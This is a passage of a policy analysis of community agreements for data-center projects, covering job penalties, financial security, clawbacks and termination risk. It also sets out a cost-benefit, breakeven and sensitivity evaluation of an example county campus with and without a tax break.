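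The Federation's *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements, most of which have other names, such as "development agreement". They come from Cedar Rapids, Iowa; Pima County, Arizona; Marysville, Ohio; DeKalb, Illinois; El Paso, Texas; Lancaster, Pennsylvania; Frederick County, Maryland; and St. Louis, Festus and Warrenton in Missouri.

| Subject | Agreements that mention it |
|---|---|
| Compliance with law | 10 |
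| Taxes; transparency; remedies; transfer to another company | 9 each |
| Public improvements; financial contributions | 8 each |
| Employment | 7 |
| Energy; water; mortgages and foreclosure | 6 each |
| Noise | 5 |
| Lighting; eminent domain | 3 each |
| Electronic waste | 2 |

Nearly all the agreements cover taxes, but only half mention noise, a subject of many residents' complaints. Even when an agreement addresses an issue, it may commit the developer to little. Pima County's agreement gives dollar figures for community contributions, but they are projections, and the developer alone decides what to pay. In DeKalb, the developer has the right to build water, sewer and road improvements beyond its site, but no obligation. Marysville's agreement requires only "commercially reasonable" cooperation on roads.

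Other terms are firm. Festus requires the developer to pay for all water and sewer improvements and lets owners of certain homes within 1,000 feet sell through a buyout program. Cedar Rapids requires the developer to report its number of employees and their wages every year.

The Federation overstates the status of the ten agreements by describing them all as executed. Its Warrenton source is a cost-benefit analysis rather than a contract, St. Louis had published only a term sheet, and Frederick County's agreement was still open for public comment. Parties can change or drop terms before signing the final contract.

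### Whether any agreement binds on jobs

According to the Federation's summary, none of the ten agreements contains binding employment requirements. However, the Federation's entries for El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis describe penalties for missing job targets.

| Place | Jobs | If the company falls short | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | 50 | Loses part or all of that year's tax grant | Signed contract |
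| Warrenton | 70 in two phases, with average pay of at least $100,000 | Makes extra payments in lieu of taxes | Cost-benefit analysis |
| St. Louis | 25 in year 1, 50 in year 2, then 100 a year | Pays $2,000 for each missing job | Term sheet |
| Marysville | About 50 | No penalty, because the figure is an estimate | Abatement agreement |
| Lancaster | About 150 at each campus | No penalty for missing that number | Draft contract |

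City of El Paso's *380 Economic Development Program Agreement* does not require the company, a Meta subsidiary, to reach 50 jobs, but it makes 50 jobs a condition of the full tax grant, which returns 80% of the company's city property tax. Each missing job lowers that share by 8 percentage points, so at 40 jobs the company gets nothing for the year. The Federation is therefore right that El Paso can't force Meta to hire anyone, but wrong to describe the target as only a projection. Warrenton and St. Louis would also charge for a shortfall if their final contracts keep the terms in these documents.

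The size of the penalty matters more than whether it exists. For the example campus, whose tax bill averages $25 million a year, the company would owe $2 million for each missing job under El Paso's formula and $2,000 under the St. Louis formula. A company would hire someone to avoid the first penalty but might pay the second to save a salary. Once the minimum reached 100 jobs, the St. Louis developer would owe only $200,000 a year if it hired nobody.

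El Paso's contract has a strong penalty for missing the jobs target, but the target is low: 50 jobs across all phases of the project combined. The company has up to 11 years from the start of building construction to reach it. Meta (2026) told the city council in June that it had committed to invest $10 billion and support 300 operational jobs. If it stopped at 50, it would lose none of its grant under the contract. A city can avoid this gap by amending the contract to raise the target whenever the company announces a larger number.

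### Which terms cover which losses

A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the town if the developer doesn't. The bank has to pay even if the developer is bankrupt, so the letter is useful when the developer is a subsidiary with no money. The City of Lancaster's draft *Community Benefits Agreement* (November 2025) requires the developer's three limited liability companies to provide a $20 million letter before construction of the first building. If the city agrees, they can instead provide a guarantee from a company with a net worth of at least $100 million.

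Without that security, the city could collect little, because the draft limits each owner's liability to its stake in the property. But the letter covers only the promised contributions, and it shrinks as the owners pay them. The last payments are due within 30 days after a building starts operating, so the letter would reach zero soon after the second building started operating. It would protect Lancaster if the developer failed during construction, but not if the data center closed in year 10.

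The city's other remedies have a similar limit. City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* describes a court order to stop operations as the city's strongest remedy, but such an order would give it no leverage over a company that has already closed. Under the draft, the parties will also negotiate an early end to the agreement if operations cease.

A town can ask a developer for financial security that lasts until roads and pipes are finished. Middlesex Township (2026), in Pennsylvania, requires a developer to post $21.75 million as a bond, letter of credit or cash deposit until it completes the required improvements for one phase.

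A clawback makes a company repay benefits if it breaks its promises. According to the Federation, if the data center in Marysville stops operating for more than a year, the city can recover up to the full tax for that year and the two before it. At the example campus, a full abatement on the buildings would be worth $100 million over ten years, and a clause like Marysville's would recover at most $30 million of it.

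Marysville secures the repayment with a lien, a claim on the property that the city can collect from the proceeds of a sale. The lien may be worth little if a bank with a large mortgage gets paid first. Frederick County deals with this by requiring lenders that could force a sale to be paid after the county. A town that wants a lien can start from the notice form in the City of New Albany's *Sample Data Center CRA Agreement* (2026), an Ohio template.

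Contracts also need to define closure carefully. The Ohio Revised Code lets a data center keep its state sales-tax exemption if it resumes operations within 18 months. A site that restarted after 15 months could owe Marysville money but keep its state exemption.

Minimum payments and damages suit a data center that stays open but shrinks. City of Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced* reports that New Albany requires minimum annual payments in return for partial abatements, so the city's revenue doesn't depend entirely on the number of employees. St. Louis instead requires damages of 15 cents for each dollar of expected tax that the project fails to produce. If the project produced no tax in an average year, it would owe about $6.5 million instead of $43 million. The damages are a useful penalty for an exaggerated forecast, but they wouldn't pay for services that relied on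 the full amount.

An agreement protects a community less if the developer can transfer its obligations to a financially weaker company. Marysville's agreement lets the developer transfer them to affiliates and buyers without the city's approval, and releases it from liability once it gives notice. Frederick County requires its written approval, which it can't unreasonably withhold, and binds later owners of the land. Lancaster's draft requires any buyer to take on the obligations but doesn't require proof that the buyer can pay. A better clause would keep the original company liable until the new one provides equal collateral.

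**Decommissioning plans.** St. Louis requires a plan for removing electronic waste if the data center is vacant for more than a year, but by then the developer may have no money or staff to write one. Lancaster's draft requires owners to remove tenants' equipment from a closed building but sets aside no money for the work. One official advised others to approve the decommissioning plan along with the data center. The plan should include an engineer's cost estimate and collateral for that amount, as many states require for wind farms.

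For the example campus, a $25 million letter of credit would cover demolition and the last tax bill on the servers. At an assumed fee of 1% a year, it would cost the company about $3.4 million in present value over 20 years, twice the $1.7 million expected loss it covers. A small county may still want it, because a $25 million loss would be hard to absorb. If the parent company is large and solvent, its written guarantee would give similar protection at a lower cost. The water debt needs no security if the developer pays for the waterworks before construction.

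### When the contract itself is the liability

A town can also lose money by trying to end an agreement. After residents objected to the Meta project in El Paso, a council member proposed canceling its incentive contract, according to Construction Reporter's *Plan to Revoke El Paso Tax Incentive for Meta Data Center*. City of El Paso (2026) reported in April that staff had already advised the council that ending the agreements without cause could expose the city to more than $1 billion in liability. That is over twice the $400 million in city tax revenue expected from the project over 25 years. The estimate covers several agreements, including the land sale, and no court has tested it.

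The company has much more freedom. It can end the incentive contract at any time and for any reason, and it doesn't have to build. Some of that freedom is reasonable, because the city pays the grants only if the company invests at least $800 million. But the contract runs for 35 years, and most of the current council members weren't in office when the city signed it.

Under Frederick County's agreement, any county action that reduces what the developer can build is automatically a breach. If the county doesn't reverse the action within 60 days, the developer can seek damages. Such clauses protect a company that has spent heavily based on the rules, but they make it expensive for a county to correct a mistake. The Federation recommends that governments offer tax breaks only if they can reopen negotiations after five years. A council could also ask for a schedule that fixes what it would owe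 if it ended the deal in any given year.

### No closure has tested these terms

Several people told the Federation that they knew of no data center that had ceased operations or been formally decommissioned. US federal agencies, however, have closed thousands since 2010, though many were small server rooms. There seems to be no case yet in which a large campus closed and a town used one of these agreements to recover its costs. A lien or guarantee that looks strong could still fail in bankruptcy court.

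Projects that stop before they open, including the 52 in Bahar and Wright's sample, are better documented. Ferguson's project stalled in May 2026, but the council approved a revised version in September. A cancellation can also leave the public with costs, because some work has to start early. Carbery reports in *City Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development* that the Festus city council approved engineering for water system improvements on September 28, before site work was tentatively set to start in November.

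The Festus agreement makes the developer pay for those improvements, but a town still needs the money before it hires the engineers. Under Lancaster's draft, the owners owe nothing beyond an initial $250,000 for planning until they have their permits, close on a construction loan and start building. A town that spent its own money on design before then couldn't recover it under such an agreement if the developer canceled.

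## One project evaluated from start to finish

The example county's board must decide whether to allow the campus and whether to grant the 75% cut in equipment tax that the company wants. The table compares the campus, with and without the tax cut, to having no campus.

At a 4% discount rate, $1 a year for 20 years is worth $13.59 today. The average tax of $25 million a year is therefore worth about $340 million, and the tax break about $153 million. (Adding up the tax year by year gives $345 million, because servers owe the most when they are new.)

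| Effect on county residents over 20 years | Full tax | With the tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Property tax | +$340 million | +$187 million |
| Public services and the new road | −$25 million | −$25 million |
| Tax from warehouses that might have used the land | −$8 million | −$8 million |
| Higher pay in permanent jobs | +$8 million | +$8 million |
| Higher pay during construction | +$2 million | +$2 million |
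| Household electricity bills, up 5% | −$24 million | −$24 million |
| Pollution from generator tests | −$3 million | −$3 million |
| Tax lost to early closure (20% chance) | −$28 million | −$15 million |
| Long-term liabilities | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Net gain before unpriced harms | +$257 million | +$117 million |
| Risk to the aquifer | Up to 185 million gallons consumed a year | Same |
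| Noise | 200 nearby homes | Same |
| Lost farmland | 300 acres | Same |

The net gain is about $12,900 per household at full tax and $5,900 with the tax break. Some assumptions are pessimistic. Electricity prices may not rise at all, for example, and part of the pollution would drift out of the county. New waterworks don't appear as a separate cost because the campus's water bills would repay the loan for them as long as the campus stayed open. The estimate also leaves out changes in home prices to avoid double counting.

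### How bad the unpriced harms would have to be

When an agency can't put a price on an effect, it can still calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. Sunstein (2024), a legal scholar, recommends this "breakeven analysis" to US federal agencies. In the example, the three unpriced harms would cancel the net gain if they cost residents a total of $8.6 million a year with the tax break ($117 million ÷ 13.59), or $18.9 million a year without it.

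Spread over the whole county, $8.6 million is $430 per household a year. If noise were the only harm, it would have to cost each of the 200 nearest households $43,000 a year to offset that gain. Sunstein suggests looking for upper and lower bounds, and for similar cases that already have a price. The largest estimated fall in home prices near a data center would lower the combined value of those 200 homes by a one-time $3.4 million, so noise alone is unlikely to outweigh the gain to the county. To offset the gain by itself, lost farmland would have to be worth about $29,000 an acre each year, far more than a farm earns.

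The risk to the aquifer is harder to dismiss. If the aquifer had a 10% chance of failing in year 10, the failure would have to cost $1.7 billion, or about $87,000 per household, to cancel the net gain. That is high but not absurd for a county where every home depends on the same groundwater. A hydrologist's report would be more useful to this board than another economic impact study.

### Changing one assumption at a time

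HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, written for British officials who appraise public projects, has separate chapters on sensitivity analysis and switching values. Sensitivity analysis means changing an assumption and repeating the calculation. A switching value is the value of an assumption at which the decision changes.

The but-for share doesn't affect whether the campus is worth having, but it determines whether the tax break is worth granting. At a share of 25%, refusing the break is worth an average of $193 million (75% of $257 million), which is $76 million more than granting it. At 90%, refusing is worth only $26 million. The switching value, above which granting the break is the better choice, is 54%. The last column of the table shows how the switching value changes under other assumptions.

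| Assumption changed | Net gain, full tax | Net gain, tax break | But-for share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $257 million | $117 million | 54% |
| Servers replaced every seven years | $215 million | $107 million | 50% |
| Replacements every six years, at 8% of the first servers' cost | $142 million | $88 million | 38% |
| Electricity prices unchanged | $281 million | $141 million | 50% |
| Household electricity bills up $31 a month | $180 million | $40 million | 78% |
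| Owner abandons the campus after year 8 | $100 million | $25 million | 75% |
| Factories would otherwise fill the site from year 4 | $6 million | −$134 million | No share is enough |
| Tax break covers 90% of all property tax | $257 million | −$24 million | No share is enough |

The 8% row is based on Google's plan in Montgomery County, Missouri. ABC 17 News reports that Google expects to buy $56 billion to $87.5 billion of equipment by 2029, but only $3.5 billion to $7 billion of replacements every six years after that. The replacement figures may be deliberately conservative, but if the example campus followed the same pattern, its net gain at full tax would fall by almost half. The tax break would also cost the county less, because there would be less equipment tax to forgive.

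Servers may also lose taxable value faster than the example assumes. Utah Business (2026) summarizes a brief from the University of Utah's Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute in which $1 billion of AI chips has a taxable value of $620 million after one year and $70 million after five. Under Utah law, much as under a fixed levy, new equipment lowers other owners' tax bills without adding to local revenue, so the county's total in the table would change little.

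Two of the electricity rows show the ends of a wide range. DataCenterAtlas.org (rickecon) cites a University of Southern California study that found no significant effect on retail prices. In Deseret News (2026), a researcher at the same university warns that utilities such as Rocky Mountain Power, which have so far absorbed the cost of data center demand, may not keep doing so. The $31 increase is the extreme case from the earlier electricity calculations, and it covers only households. If the county's businesses and public buildings paid as much extra as its households did, the net gain with the tax break would become a loss of $61 million.

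Closure after year 8 doesn't reverse the result by itself, even if the owner leaves the county's residents with about $50 million of debts and cleanup costs, because the campus has paid eight years of tax by then. But closure combined with the $31 increase would leave residents $13 million worse off with the tax break, so a board should also test the bad outcomes together.

The last two rows reverse the result. A county with a manufacturer ready to fill the site should probably refuse the tax break, and possibly the campus too. A very large tax break also reverses the result. The example county needs to collect at least 18% of the full tax to cover the priced costs, and the 90% abatement that Independence, Missouri, gave Nebius would leave it well short of that.

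The choice of discount rate matters less. At 7%, the net gain with the tax break is still about $92 million.

### The same campus in four accounts

For HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the value of a proposal includes its effects on "the whole population served by the UK government". The account above covers one county's residents. Other groups can get a different result from the same campus, here with the tax break:

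| Account | Main assumptions | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Host town | 1,000 households; receives 5% of the property tax; pays for fire equipment, training and road upkeep | −$1 million, or −$4 million if the 200 nearest homes lose 6.8% of their value |
| County | As in the first table | +$117 million |
| The utility's other customers | 5% increase in bills that total $240 million a year | −$163 million |
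| State treasury | Full sales-tax exemption with a but-for share of 30% | −$273 million |

The results can't simply be added up, because households in the county are also customers of the utility and pay state taxes.

A fairly small payment could change the result for the example town. High Hill, a town near Google's Missouri site, has a budget of about $175,000 a year. According to ABC 17 News, it would receive 5% of Google's $5 million yearly payment, or $250,000. KRCU (2026) reports its share as $500,000 a year for 20 years. After counting the fall in home values, the example town would be more than $2 million ahead with the larger payment and about $1 million short with the smaller one.

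The result for the utility's other customers depends on how the utility divides its costs. If the campus paid for all its new equipment and its peak-hour share of the existing equipment, the other customers would save about $35 million a year instead of losing $12 million. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026), which represents residential customers, notes that all consumers have historically shared the cost of transmission upgrades for data centers.

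The state's loss comes from the earlier sales-tax example, in which it forgives $30 million a year and gains $3 million in other taxes. At a but-for share of 90%, the state roughly breaks even. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, found a similar pattern in Georgia, where they expected the state to forgo $625 million in 2026 and recover about $51 million. They used a but-for share of 30%, while the state's 2022 evaluation had assumed 90%, a figure borrowed from Virginia.

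Justice and Shepherd also calculate that the exemption adds $2.86 to Georgia's economy for each dollar forgone, compared with $1.32 if the state had spent the money on public services. The economy can grow this way even while the treasury loses money. But the $2.86 is a gross figure from an input-output model, so it can't show that Georgians are better off.

Some of the largest costs may fall on people not included in any of these accounts. In a working paper described by Fortune (2026), Carnegie Mellon University economist Nicholas Muller estimates that the electricity used by about 2,800 data centers last year caused $25 billion in damage from air pollution and greenhouse gases. That averages about $9 million per data center, slightly more than the example county's yearly net gain with the tax break.

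### How evaluations of real projects compare

In *Economic and Labor Market Impacts*, Mansour of Columbus State University evaluates a $5.2 billion data center proposed in Columbus, Georgia. Using an input-output model, the study estimates that 50 direct jobs would support 583 jobs in the region. That is nearly 12 jobs for each direct one, compared with two in the example's gross estimate. The ratio is probably high because the model starts from $290 million of yearly operating output rather than from the payroll. Mansour doesn't price the effects on housing, infrastructure or the environment, or compare the project with another use of the site, so the study can't show whether residents would gain overall. Mansour does check whether the region has enough workers, which is useful and missing from the example. Building over three years would take about 2,344 construction workers a year and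 strain several trades, while a five-year schedule would need 1,406 a year.

PFM Group Consulting came closer to a net figure for Prince William County, Virginia, but did not put a dollar value on harms outside the county budget. A break-even calculation partly makes up for this omission. Those harms would have had to reach $80.5 million in 2022, or about $165 per resident, to cancel the county's gain after service costs. The New Mexico Economic Development Department (2025) discounted ten years of net public benefits from Project Jupiter, a data center campus, at 5%. That estimate also covers only government budgets, and ten years is too short to show what happens as a campus ages.

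### What to obtain before voting

A council with little time should start with the figures that could change the result most. This ranking is for the example county:

| Figure to obtain | Who has it | Difference it can make |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence that the company would go elsewhere without the tax break | The company, through written rival offers and its own forecasts | $226 million in the value of refusing, between but-for shares of 2% and 90% |
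| 2. How the state taxes servers, and when the company will replace them | Assessor; company | $187 million at full tax if servers are exempt; $115 million if replacements are as small as Google's |
| 3. How long the campus will run, and who guarantees its debts | Company; its lenders | $92 million with the tax break, if the owner abandons it after year 8 |
| 4. Household electricity bills with and without the campus | Utility; state commission | $77 million, if bills rise by $31 a month instead of $7.50 |
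| 5. Water use on the hottest day, and who pays for new capacity | Company; water utility | $17 million to $68 million with cooling towers |
| 6. Number of residents hired, and their gain in pay | Company; local employers | About $14 million |
| 7. Other realistic uses of the land | Economic development office | About $8 million, but more than $250 million if a manufacturer would fill the site |

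The last item is worth checking early because a few phone calls may show whether any serious alternative exists. The aquifer is not in the ranking because it has no price, but a county that relies on wells should treat the hydrologist's report as equally urgent.

The tax treatment of servers is also a major factor outside this example. The Tax Foundation (2025), a think tank that criticizes taxes on business equipment, found that these taxes made up more than 20% of data centers' total federal, state and local tax burden across 12 jurisdictions.

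RTI International recommends independent measurement and written, enforceable commitments. The county needs baseline readings of noise, well levels and water use before construction starts, since nobody can reconstruct them later.

Residents also need time to examine the figures. On May 22, KRCU reported that it wasn't clear how much tax Google's Montgomery County project would bring in or how much the county would forgo. The commissioners had scheduled a hearing on their cost-benefit analysis for June 8. According to KBIA, they unanimously approved the tax package that day.
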